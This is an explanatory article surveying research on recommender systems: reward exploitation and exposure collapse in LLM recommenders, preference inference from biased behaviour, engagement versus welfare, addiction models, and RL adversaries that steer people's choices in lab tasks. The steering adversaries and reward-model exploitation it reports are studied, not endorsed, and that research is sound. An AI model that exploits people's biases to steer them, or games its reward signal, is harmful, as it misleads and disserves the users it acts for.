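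Suppose that viewers finish 60% of light clips and 80% of documentaries. The designer has assumed that taste runs along a single scale, so that viewers finish light clips with probability θ and documentaries with probability 1 − θ. This assumption rules out the truth, which is that viewers like both. The site picks the θ that best fits its records. If light clips make up a share π of what it shows, the best fit is

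θ = 0.6π + (1 − 0.8)(1 − π).

A site that shows only light clips learns θ = 0.6. It correctly predicts that viewers will finish 60% of light clips, but its prediction for documentaries, 40%, is half the true figure, so it keeps showing light clips. A site that starts with documentaries learns θ = 0.2 and keeps showing documentaries. Game theorists call each outcome a Berk–Nash equilibrium, which means that an action is the best choice according to the model that best fits the data the action produces.

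More data of the same kind would not help the first site, because its predictions about the videos it shows are already perfect. A little experimentation would not be enough either. If 10% of the videos it shows are documentaries, the best fit is θ = 0.56, which still favours light clips. The model would favour documentaries only if they made up more than 25% of what the site shows. But even at 10%, the designer could find the error by checking predictions separately for each kind of video, since viewers finish 80% of documentaries and the model predicts 44%.

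When both rates are below 50%, as they usually are for sales, the same model never settles on one product. Suppose product A sells 10% of the time and product B 20%. A shop that shows only A concludes that B would sell 90% of the time and switches to B. It then finds that B sells 20% of the time, concludes that A would sell 80% of the time, and switches back.

Most recommenders have far more flexible models than this, with separate estimates for each item, so they are unlikely to fail so rigidly. But every recommender has to use responses to items it often shows to predict responses to items it rarely shows, and its own choices determine which items are in each group.

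### When everyone gets the same recommendations

*What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that learns to recommend products from another model's scores. The scores came from collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from the behaviour of people with similar histories. The language model first learned to imitate Amazon customers' purchases, and RL then rewarded it for recommending products with high scores.

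Li and colleagues counted how many different products the system ranked first across all users. In tests with two product categories and two ways of encoding products, training on the scores reduced this number by 36% to 80%. They call a drop of 30% or more exposure collapse. When the scoring model ranked the products itself, it gave different people different recommendations, so it was not the direct cause. On beauty products, it ranked 3,407 different items first, compared with 837 for the language model trained on its scores.

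To find the cause, they split each score into two parts:

score = the item's average score across users + this user's difference from that average.

Suppose a sunscreen has an average score of 6 and a hair dye has an average of 2. One user's scores are 5.5 for the sunscreen and 5 for the dye. The sunscreen's full score is higher, although it is 0.5 points below average and the dye's is 3 points above average. Li and colleagues trained separate systems on the user's full score, the item's average score, and the difference between the two. In a further version, they divided the difference by how much the item's score usually varies between users.

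| Reward | Beauty: different items ranked first | Beauty: hit rate | Sports: different items ranked first | Sports: hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 1,317 | 8.5% | 840 | 4.7% |
| Full score | 837 | 8.4% | 169 | 4.2% |
| Item average only | 32 | 3.2% | 15 | 3.1% |
| User's difference only | 1,830 | 8.1% | 699 | 4.3% |
| Difference, rescaled | 1,915 | 8.2% | 1,652 | 4.6% |

The hit rate is how often the top ten recommendations included the next product the person bought. The table shows results for the encoding in which a product's code describes its content, which had the larger effects. On sports products, the rescaled reward led to 9.8 times as many different first choices as the full score.

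The variety of recommendations hardly changed when the reward was a random number, so RL alone did not cause the collapse. A likely explanation is that an item with a high average score earns a good reward for almost every user, so training across users keeps pushing the system in the same direction, while the personal part of the score pushes it in different directions for different people.

Much of the harm did not show up in overall accuracy. On beauty products, the overall hit rate barely moved when the system trained on the full score. But among people whose next purchase was a moderately popular item, the hit rate fell by between 9% and 56% across the four settings. Recommendations did not get worse for people who wanted bestsellers.

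By removing an item's average, the correction also removes useful information, since a product that most people like is often a good guess. With this encoding, removing the average lowered the hit rate on beauty products from 8.4% to 8.1%. With another scoring model that Li and colleagues tried, the rescaled reward increased the number of different first choices on sports products from 412 to 3,079 but reduced the hit rate from 4.8% to 3.9%. All of these tests used past purchases, so they do not show whether live customers would prefer the more varied recommendations.

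### Staying close to logged behaviour

If a model is reliable only near the data it learned from, a designer can keep the new policy close to the old one. Taobao's penalty on long action vectors was a rough way of doing this. The usual method maximises

expected reward − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where KL measures how far the new policy π is from the original policy π₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy then chooses each action with a probability proportional to π₀(a) e^(r(a)/β). If the model overrates an item's reward r by 1, the item's odds are too high by a factor of 2.7 when β = 1 and about 22,000 when β = 0.1. The penalty therefore limits the damage from an error, but it limits the benefit from a real improvement by the same factor.

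*Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) applies this formula to live-stream recommendations at the Chinese video company Kuaishou. It uses predicted clicks as the reward because clicks are more common than follows or gifts, and so can be predicted more reliably. But such a penalty does not always help. When Li and colleagues made theirs ten times stronger, the number of different first choices changed by at most about 23, possibly because even the stronger penalty was too weak.

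In *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the online shop JD.com tested another way to stay close to the logs. They started with a system that had learned to imitate customers' choices, and used the shop's existing click predictor as the reward. Training on this reward alone raised the average predicted click score from 0.198 to 0.216, but the hit rate fell from 11.0% to 10.4%, and the share of outputs that matched no real product rose from 0.08% to 0.89%. The hit rate dropped sharply when they enlarged the training set.

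They then trained on both the reward and customers' actual choices. The predicted click score rose further, to 0.239, and imitating customers' choices kept the hit rate at 11.1%, but the share of outputs that matched no real product still rose to 0.59%. In a live test, views of product pages increased by only 0.09%, which was not statistically significant, so the higher predicted score brought no clear benefit.

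The final version used the reward only for training examples where the system was unsure of the right product and the click predictor ranked that product well above unrelated ones. In a preliminary analysis, about 12% of examples qualified. The hit rate rose to 11.6%, and in a separate live test product page views increased by a statistically significant 0.43%. The two live tests ran in different weeks against different versions of the site, so they do not measure how much better the final version was.

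The preliminary analysis is open to the selection effect. The researchers picked examples in which the system had ranked the right product low among 50 candidates, and the click predictor moved it up by 11 places on average. But because the product started low, a random reshuffle would also have moved it up by about five places. The hit rates and live results do not have this problem.

### Penalising uncertainty

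Another remedy is to subtract a penalty from each predicted reward, with a larger penalty for less certain predictions. In the shop with 500 familiar and 500 unfamiliar products, subtracting two standard errors reduces the best-looking familiar product from 13% to 11% and the best-looking unfamiliar one from 22% to 14%, so the shop still promotes the unfamiliar product. The penalty has to exceed about three standard errors before the shop promotes the familiar one, because among 500 products there will usually be one whose predicted reward is about three standard errors too high. A designer therefore needs a larger penalty when the system has more options to search.

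With a penalty of four standard errors, the familiar product wins by 9% to 6%. But a new product that really sells 15% of the time would score below zero after 56 showings and lose to a familiar one that sells 10% of the time. The penalty protects the shop from lucky estimates by making it harder for new and niche products to get attention.

Designers often measure uncertainty with an ensemble, a set of models that they train separately. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier recommender, DORL, that averages the models' predictions and uses the reward

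r = average prediction − λ₁ × uncertainty + λ₂ × variety.

The uncertainty is the largest variance that any of the models gives for the prediction. The last term is higher where the logged recommendations were more varied. It counteracts the tendency of popular items to become even more popular, which an uncertainty penalty alone could strengthen. In *DARLR*, the estimates and penalties also change during training as the system compares each user with similar ones. This method did better than competing methods on four benchmark datasets, although such tests don't show how live users would respond.

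Older evidence also supports this kind of pessimism. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (2023) describes experiments by Jeunen and Goethals in which policies that used cautious estimates made better recommendations than policies that used the most likely ones. *Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank* (2022) extends the idea from single items to whole lists.

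An ensemble can detect only errors on which its members disagree. If four models had independent errors of 2 points, averaging them would halve the error, and the best-looking of 1,000 equal products would appear to sell at 13.2% instead of the 16.5% expected with a single model. If half of the error variance were common to all four, the figure would be 15.1%. Models trained on the same records share errors from unlucky samples, and models of the same form share false assumptions. Four conditional logits, for example, would all give similar wrong values for near-duplicates.

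### Planning for the worst case

A designer who cannot tell which of several user models is right can choose the policy with the best worst-case result across them. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) defines a version in which the system maximises the lowest reward over all models consistent with the data.

In the earlier three-item example, the cautious choice is b₁ and then a, which is worth at least 0.65, while the list of b₁ and b₂ is worth only 0.50 in the worst case.

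The result depends heavily on which models the designer considers plausible. Suppose we add a model in which users dislike a so much that they leave as soon as they see it. Any list that contains a is now worth nothing in the worst case, and the cautious choice is again b₁ and b₂. With enough unlikely models in the set, the system would avoid every recommendation that anyone could dislike. The set can also be too narrow. If all the models have the same mathematical form, such as a logit with different weights, the worst case among them can still be better than reality.

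Robotics researchers use a less extreme method called domain randomisation. They vary the friction and appearance of objects in a simulator so that a robot cannot rely on any one setting. Suh and colleagues explain that a policy trained in a single simulated environment can fail when conditions change. Making their own simulated user more varied improved the resulting assistant, but training the simulator on real users' messages helped more.

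### Testing with real users

Live tests measure real responses, so a policy cannot do well in them by exploiting a simulator. In a live test at JD.com, a large rise in predicted clicks had no clear effect on customers. But live tests are noisy. *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports a 15-day test on the home page of 1688, a Chinese wholesale site. The value of sales was 3.4% higher with the new recommender than with the existing one, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8% to 6.1%.

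The selection effect applies here too. If a company ran 20 tests of this precision on changes that did nothing, the best one would appear to raise sales by about 2.5%. A company that picks the best of many changes therefore needs to test it again to measure its effect. An RL algorithm that compares thousands of policies could not test each one this way.

A system can also learn directly from live responses. Kuaishou used to train its recommender with a reward model, which *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes as susceptible to exploitation. Kuaishou replaced it with a reward based on how long people watched a video, compared with how long they had watched other videos of similar length. At first the system learned only from responses to an older system's recommendations. Viewing time rose, but people watched 0.9% fewer videos and wrote 5.0% fewer comments than with the previous version.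 When the training data also included responses to the new system's own recommendations, people watched 0.7% more videos and wrote 6.4% more comments. The amount of training data was about the same, which suggests that the system benefited from data on where its own recommendations failed.

Real feedback did not clearly outperform the reward model. On Kuaishou's main app, the time people spent rose by 0.30% with real feedback and 0.27% with the reward model, but comments rose by 0.9% with real feedback and 15.5% with the reward model. The engineers attribute this to the reward model's wider mix of goals, since the reward based on real feedback came mainly from viewing time.

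Using real feedback did not stop recommendations from narrowing either. When the new system handled all requests in a small test group, likes on the main app rose by 15%, but views of newly uploaded videos fell by 45% there and by 37% on a lighter version of the app. The system had changed in other ways too, so the reward may not be the cause. The drop still matters, because a video that nobody sees produces no feedback, and the system cannot learn that it was worth showing.

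Users can also adapt to a system during a test, a problem that *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) examines for AI assistants. Suppose an assistant succeeds at 90% of routine tasks and 40% of difficult ones. If people bring it equal numbers of each, it succeeds 65% of the time. If they learn to bring it four routine tasks for every difficult one, its success rate rises to 80% although it has not improved. A test can also miss a real improvement. When a company introduces a much better assistant, people who have learned not to ask for help with difficult tasks may not try them again before the test ends.

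## What happens when people's choices do not show what they want?

A live test with real users can expose a system that predicts their choices badly, but it is less likely to expose one that predicts their choices well and misunderstands what they want. If a viewer watches a fifth episode and regrets it in the morning, the site may have predicted the choice well and still served the viewer badly.

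To infer people's preferences from their behaviour, a designer has to separate those preferences from biases, the systematic ways people fail to act on their preferences. Records of behaviour alone are not enough to do this, however many the designer has.

### One choice, two explanations

Suppose a streaming site automatically starts the next episode at midnight, and a subscriber watches it on 73% of nights. One explanation is that the subscriber values the episode 1 unit more than going to bed. A conditional logit with two options then gives a probability of watching of σ(1) ≈ 73%, where σ is the logistic function. Another explanation is that the subscriber values going to bed 1 unit more, but autoplay adds a pull of 2 units toward watching that has nothing to do with what they want. The probability is then σ(−1 + 2), which is also about 73%. The site should keep autoplay if the first explanation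 is right, but switch it off if the second is.

An experiment might not settle which explanation is right. Suppose the site switches autoplay off and the share falls to 27%. The second explanation predicts this, since σ(−1) = 27%. But the first also fits if pressing a button takes the subscriber 2 units of effort, because σ(1 − 2) is also 27%. Most people would reject the first explanation because hardly anybody minds pressing a button that much. They would probably be right, but they would be relying on their own idea of what people care about, which is not in the viewing records.

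Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this point. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because we can always choose a planner that produces the same behaviour whatever the reward is. Even an observer who knew what the person would do in every possible situation could not rule out any reward function.

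Scientists often deal with such problems by choosing the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this does not help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and find that three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at every moment.
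- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and always picks the worst option.

Each of these needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines of code. A realistic explanation also has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's Social Security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such details make realistic explanations longer, but they present this as a conjecture because nobody has formally defined "realistic".

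Another part of their argument does not depend on the conjecture. Reversing both the reward function and how the planner responds to it leaves the behaviour the same and makes the program hardly any longer. We therefore cannot use simplicity to distinguish a person's preferences from their exact opposite.

Designers can dismiss the idea that people hate everything they choose, but cases like autoplay are harder because both explanations are believable. To choose between them, a designer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want or what counts as acting reasonably. People often agree about when somebody else is being irrational, so they must share many of these assumptions. A designer whose recommender treats every click as a sign of preference is also making a normative assumption, which is that people have no biases.

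### People who are still finding out what they like

A person's early choices can also be misleading because the person does not yet know what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from such a person's choices. In one example, a film viewer tries several genres before settling on thrillers. The observer sees which films the viewer picks but not how much the viewer enjoys them.

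They first assume only that the viewer is a no-regret learner, meaning that the viewer's average loss per choice, compared with always picking the best option, shrinks towards zero. An observer can then do almost as well as the viewer by assuming the viewer's latest choice is best. But the observer may learn nothing about the other options. Someone who picks thrillers every time might enjoy all genres equally or only thrillers. If the site runs out of new thrillers, these choices give it no basis for deciding what to suggest next.

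Their other, stronger assumption is that the viewer follows the conditional logit, using estimates of enjoyment that become accurate over time. Such a viewer still picks less enjoyable genres occasionally, and how often they pick each genre shows how much they like it. Suppose thrillers are worth 1 and two other genres are worth 0, so an experienced viewer picks them 58%, 21% and 21% of the time. If the viewer spreads the first 30 picks evenly and then chooses like an experienced viewer, an observer who converts the overall frequencies into utilities will estimate the advantage of thrillers at 0.71 after 100 picks and 0.97 after 1,000. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the error shrinks in this way for any viewer who learns fast enough and keeps trying every option, provided the observer knows how random the viewer's choices are.

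A viewer who makes some mistakes can therefore reveal more than one who always picks their favourite. But this result also depends on the normative assumption that the viewer's choices settle into a pattern that reflects true enjoyment. The subscriber who stays up because of autoplay may also settle into a stable pattern, and the method would then count the effect of autoplay as enjoyment.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

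Kleinberg and colleagues turn their example of the party guest and the potato chips into a mathematical model of a media platform. They divide each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and assume that the person really wants what the reflective self wants.

A user sees one item after another. At first, each item is worth v on average to the reflective self, but watching it takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q, and otherwise gets no further value from the session. The impulsive self wants the next item with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's moreishness. When it does, the user watches that item without considering whether to leave.

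A session therefore has two parts. The first lasts until the reflective self has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − q) items on average, each with a net value of v − W. The second lasts until the impulsive self lets go, which takes another p/(1 − p) items, each of which wastes time worth W. This gives

expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The reflective self decides whether to visit the site, and stays away if the expected welfare is negative. The table shows what happens for several kinds of feed when W = 1.

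| Feed | v | q | p | Items per session | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Stays interesting for longer | 2 | 0.947 | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| Harder to stop watching | 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| Even harder to stop watching | 2 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |
| Padded out | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 4 |

The second and third feeds both nearly double the length of a session, but one almost doubles the user's welfare and the other removes most of it. A platform that measures only session length cannot tell them apart. If it keeps making the feed more moreish, sessions keep getting longer until the user suddenly quits, with no earlier warning in the session lengths.

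The problem in the last row does not involve the impulsive self. A series of long instructional videos can keep people watching because they take longer to find what they came for. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content is worse for users than the best available content, it is either more moreish or, like the padded feed, holds people's interest for longer while giving them less value per item.

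Moreishness is not always bad, because content that is hard to resist may also be more enjoyable on reflection. Suppose that v = 2 + p and q stays at 0.9. Welfare then peaks at 14.7 when p is about 0.68 and sessions last 12 items, so a platform that increases engagement by raising p helps its users up to that point. Session length keeps rising until p is about 0.95, when it peaks at about 30 items, but by then welfare has fallen to zero.

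A small survey could show which side of the peak a platform is on. In the second feed in the table, people who watch one more item are better off by 1 unit on average, so people with longer sessions should report being more satisfied. In the third feed, average welfare is the same for sessions of every length. If p were higher than q, satisfaction would eventually fall as sessions got longer. The platform could use the survey results to decide how far to trust its much larger engagement records.

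The model is purely theoretical, and it treats the reflective self as always right. But a person who plans to spend the evening answering work emails and impulsively watches a comedy with a friend instead may later be glad they did.

### What people say they want to see

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with what users said they wanted. At the time, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or staying on it for at least two minutes.

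In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. Researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

The table gives the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the most recent ones, in standard deviations.

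| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of political opponents after reading | −0.17 |

People slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, so the audit does not show that engagement-based ranking gives people a worse feed in general. But the advantage was tiny, considering that the alternative involved no prediction. If ratings followed a bell curve, a tweet picked by the algorithm would be rated higher than a recent one about 52% of the time, or about 45% of the time if it was political. Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with the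 chronological feed. For political tweets, engagement and stated preferences seem to conflict.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by how much the person had said they wanted to see them. The top ten were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's selection, mostly because they included fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Ranking tweets by what people say they want may therefore give them a more one-sided view of politics.

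The re-ranking used only about 20 tweets, half of which the engagement algorithm had selected. A larger pool might have included civil tweets from political opponents that people would welcome. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they rated tweets one by one in a survey rather than while scrolling through a feed. Some may have been reluctant to admit that they enjoy an angry argument.

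For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues surveyed 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in September and October 2024. They asked how important users found 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and security, rather than asking about individual posts. A language model labelled the values that posts expressed, and the researchers checked which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the main feed.

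People's own values had an average rank correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that the algorithm promoted. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order of importance, and −1 the reverse order. The correlation with the values the algorithm promoted was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a replication, it was −0.20 for Democrats and slightly positive for Republicans.

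One possible cause is that people reply to posts they disagree with. Among Democrats, the correlation between their values and those in the posts they engaged with was 0.41 for reposts and 0.25 for likes, but −0.07 for replies. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. At that maximum, replies would account for about two-thirds of the total weight if every other interaction counted the same as a like. Arguing with a stranger could therefore greatly affect what the algorithm shows someone next.

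The evidence for this cause is thin. It comes from only 961 interactions by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues did not test the cause experimentally. A mismatch in values also does not prove that people dislike the posts. Someone who cares little about tradition may still want to read about a royal wedding.

### Is it dangerous for a system to know people's biases?

If behaviour reflects both preferences and biases, a system that learns to predict it may learn to exploit the biases. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that a system is more dangerous if it learns people's biases than if it learns their preferences. A system that has learned only biases can achieve its objective without giving people anything in return, whereas one that has learned only preferences has to offer them something they value.

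They illustrate this with a simulated recommender that picks one video a day from 1,000 new ones. Each video has five features related to preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five related to biases, such as cliff-hangers. Each user has a matching set of ten numbers. If D is the squared distance between the video and the user on the preference features, and B is the squared distance on the bias features, the user watches the whole video with probability

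e^(−D − B).

Watching is worth 10 − 100D to the user, and doing something else is worth 0. The value of watching does not depend on B, because tricks that keep people watching do not benefit them. Most of the systems are designed only to get the video watched, and they differ in the information they start with about the user.

On average across 150 users, an engagement-seeking system that knew users' preferences and biases got them to watch 77% of the time, but left them worse off by about 2.4 units a day. A system that always picked the video closest to the user's preferences got people to watch 46% of the time, but left them about 3 units better off.

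The claim that engagement-seeking systems leave people worse off than no video at all depends on where the formula puts the break-even point. Preferences and biases have the same influence on watching, so we can estimate the typical distances from the published results. A 77% chance of watching means that D + B is about 0.26, so D is about half that, or 0.13. The value of a watched video is then 10 − 13 = −3, or −2.3 a day after allowing for unwatched videos, close to the reported figure. Gorman and Armstrong set the break-even point at D = 0.10. If it were 0.15, the same system choosing the same videos would leave users about 1.5 units a day better off than no video. The system that served preferences would still do better, at about 5.3, so its advantage does not depend on the break-even point.

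The simulation gives less support to the conclusion about knowledge. At first, an engagement-seeking system given only users' preferences did less harm than one given only their biases. But each inferred the missing information from what users watched, and both moved towards the behaviour of the system given full information, so starting with preferences merely delayed the harm. Users also watched equally many videos under the two systems, because preferences and biases play symmetric roles in the formula. There is no reason to expect the same symmetry on real platforms.

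The large gap, from −2.4 to +3, is between two systems that both have information about the user's preferences but differ in their goal. Information about biases could even help a system with the better goal. Suppose one video has D = 0.03 and B = 1, while another has D = 0.04 and B = 0.4. The first is slightly closer to the user's preferences and worth 7 if watched, but the user watches it only 36% of the time, so its expected value is 2.5. The second is worth 6 if watched, and the user watches it 64% of the time, so its expected value is 3.9. A system with information only about preferences would pick the first video. One that also had information about biases could pick the second, although it would then be using people's weaknesses to steer them for their own good.

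A less manipulative reason to model biases is to correct for them. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a platform can ask people how much they wanted to watch and compare this with how much they watched. If people wanted to watch 10 items and watched 19, the platform can infer from the 9 unwanted items that p = 0.9. It could then add reminders to take a break. Suppose it replaces every fifth item on average with a break that has no value, gives the impulsive self no reason to continue, and leaves the reflective self's interest unchanged. In the third feed in the table, sessions shorten from 19 items to about 15, including the breaks, and welfare rises from 1 to 4.9. In the first feed, where nobody watches more than they want to, the same breaks reduce welfare from 10 to 7.5. Without learning about its users' biases, a platform could not tell whether breaks would help.

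Gorman and Armstrong recommend learning people's values directly instead of learning their biases and then inferring their values from their behaviour. Surveys can do some of this, but platforms have far more clicks than survey answers. To use the clicks as well, a platform has to assume something about people's biases, and assuming they have none is usually the worst choice for situations where people most need protection.

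### Habit, planning and compulsive use

Kleinberg and colleagues' impulsive self does not change from one visit to the next. In models of addiction, repeated use can build a habit. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, simulate users whose decisions combine two kinds of RL. A model-free part learns habits from past rewards, and a model-based part plans by predicting where each action leads. The value of action a in state s is

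Q(s, a) = βQ_plan(s, a) + (1 − β)Q_habit(s, a),

where β is the weight on planning. Suppose that opening an app has a habit value of 2 and a planned value of −1, because it often leads to a lost evening, and that doing something else is worth 0. The user opens the app if β is below two-thirds, even though the planning part correctly predicts that it is a bad idea.

Livella and colleagues simulated a recommender that learns which content users accept. In the simulation, a short session has a 50% chance of turning into a long one, which can have harmful after-effects. They compared a recommender that only maximises engagement with one that has two parts. The first part gets a reward of 1 when a user accepts a recommendation and −1 when the user rejects it. The second part gets 1 when the user avoids the content and −1 for prolonged use. They ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type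 of user.

With the engagement-maximising recommender, most users who found most content addictive ended up repeatedly choosing short-term rewards over their long-term interests. Users who found most content non-addictive gradually left the platform. The two-part recommender led more users to alternate between social media and healthier activities, but many eventually left. When both parts learned from every interaction, balanced use became more stable and addiction fell substantially. Livella and colleagues conclude that a platform could reduce addiction without losing engagement.

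The researchers invented the simulated users and their after-effects, so the result shows only that such a design can work if addiction has roughly this form. The two-part recommender also treats long sessions as harmful instead of inferring what users prefer. In the table of feeds above, 19 items could mean a welfare of 19 or 1, and a penalty on long sessions would discourage both.

*Balancing Benefits and Risks* (Bolis, Livella and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the model, whose results suggest that planning protects people only if they know what the alternatives are. Across 900 simulations for each setting, fewer users became addicted when planning had more weight. But when the researchers made the healthy state invisible to users, many more became addicted, including users who gave equal weight to planning and habit. However, the study counts any user who does not follow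 the best possible policy as addicted, so some of these users may just have been mistaken about their options.

Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, look for addiction in records of real viewing. They fit the equation

utility = aC − ½bC² + wCT,

where C is the time spent on the current video (on a logarithmic scale), T is a running total of earlier viewing in the session that gives less weight to some videos than others, and w measures how much earlier viewing increases the appeal of watching more. They found a positive w in two datasets of short-video use, one from 10,000 volunteers and the other from 1,411 users of Kuaishou. They found almost no such effect in records of advertising clicks on Taobao.

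The records contain no direct measure of utility, so Xu and colleagues use the predicted chance of a click plus the share of the video the person watched. This makes the result hard to interpret, because people who like short videos more tend to watch more of both earlier and later videos. If the analysis pools them with everyone else, w can be positive even if nobody is addicted. Xu and colleagues also chose settings that make the running total depend almost entirely on one or two videos, which is a short history for studying a habit.

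Even a perfect estimate of w would not show whether people regret their viewing. The economic theory behind the equation assumes that people consider a habit's future effects and choose it rationally, but a viewer who does this and one who wants to stop could have the same viewing records.

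## Can a system steer its users' choices and preferences?

A system can steer people's choices without changing what they want, for example by putting the cheapest flight on the second page of results for someone who wants it. It can also cause a preference shift, a change in what they want. Someone who sees mostly luxury resorts for a year may lose interest in cheap holidays.

The difference affects how we can judge the influence. A traveller who later finds the cheaper flight knows they lost money, because they still want what they wanted before. If the system has changed the traveller's preferences, they may be delighted with the expensive resort, so their satisfaction does not show whether the influence was good for them.

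### Steering choices in the laboratory

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced a competition to find out how far a program can steer people without making one option more valuable than the other. A participant chooses between two buttons 100 times and sees after each choice whether it earned a small reward. The program must assign exactly 25 rewards to each button, but it decides on which trials. Its goal is to make the participant choose one button, the target, as often as possible. Participants never see whether the button they didn't choose would have earned a reward, so a program can assign the non-target button's rewards to trials on which they are unlikely to press it.

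There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to place the rewards in advance. Dan and Loewenstein compared a few strategies on a simulated participant who kept a running estimate of each button's reward and usually pressed the one with the higher estimate. The table shows how often this participant chose the target button.

| How the program placed the rewards | Fixed in advance | Adapted to each choice |
|---|---|---|
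| Target's rewards first, the other button's last | 55% | – |
| Optimised for the right choice model | 64% | 70% |
| Optimised for a different choice model | 53% | 52% |

Optimisation with the wrong choice model did worse than a simple rule of thumb. A system therefore needs an accurate model of people whether it is designed to steer them or to serve them.

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used RL to steer real people in the same task and two others. They worked in three steps:

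1. They trained a neural network to imitate people, using records of people who had done the task under ordinary conditions.
2. They used RL to train a second program, the adversary, on this imitation. The adversary earned a reward when the simulated person did what the researchers wanted.
3. They ran the adversary with new participants. In the button task and a trust game, the imitation network also followed each person's choices and gave the adversary a summary of that person's history.

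Taobao trained its search engine in much the same way.

For the button task, the model imitating people was trained on the choices of 484 participants. Another 157 people on Mechanical Turk then faced the adversary and chose the target button 70% of the time, although both buttons had equal rewards. The adversary typically rewarded the target several times in a row, then used up the other button's rewards while the participant was choosing the target. With some simulated participants, who tended to try the other button once and go straight back to the target, the adversary placed a reward behind the other button just after they had left it.

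The adversary did better with the imitation (76%) than with people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the two groups of participants may have differed. Model exploitation could also explain part of the gap because, as they acknowledge, an adversary can push the imitation into situations its training data did not cover.

In the second task, participants had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only the timing of the rare symbols and had no information about how each person was doing. It put more of the rare symbols near the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

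The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round the participant received 20 units of money and could send some to a partner. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the partner decided how much to return. Two adversaries played the partner's role. They were trained by the same method and differed only in their reward. One, trained to earn as much as possible, repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It played 209 participants and earned significantly more than a partner that repaid random amounts. The other, trained to make the two players' earnings equal, played 155 participants and produced a smaller gap than the random partner did. If a participant sent 10 units, for example, this adversary returned about a third of the resulting 30, which left both players with about 20.

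### What won the competition

The program that steered people best in Dan and Loewenstein's competition was designed by hand, without RL or a mathematical choice model. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, based it on the idea that people like regularity. Participants who kept pressing the target button earned a reward on every second press, then on every third, fourth and fifth. If they tried the other button, the pattern stopped until they returned to the target. To keep participants from finding the other button's rewards, the program assigned them to trials when the participant seemed committed to the target, and left any remaining ones for the end.

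The competition tested all the entries on 3,521 people. The 262 who faced this program chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost exactly as often as with the RL adversary. The effect size was large (d = 1.16). *Behind RaCaS*, a blog post by a member of the team, reports that the team's best fixed schedule reached about 64%, which was not significantly different from the best fixed schedule in the competition. Adapting to each person therefore added about 6 percentage points.

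The winning program never made the target more valuable, and its steering cost participants a few cents each on average. Those who faced it collected about 25 rewards, worth one cent each, which was no more than they would have earned by pressing buttons at random. Participants who faced other programs averaged at least 28.

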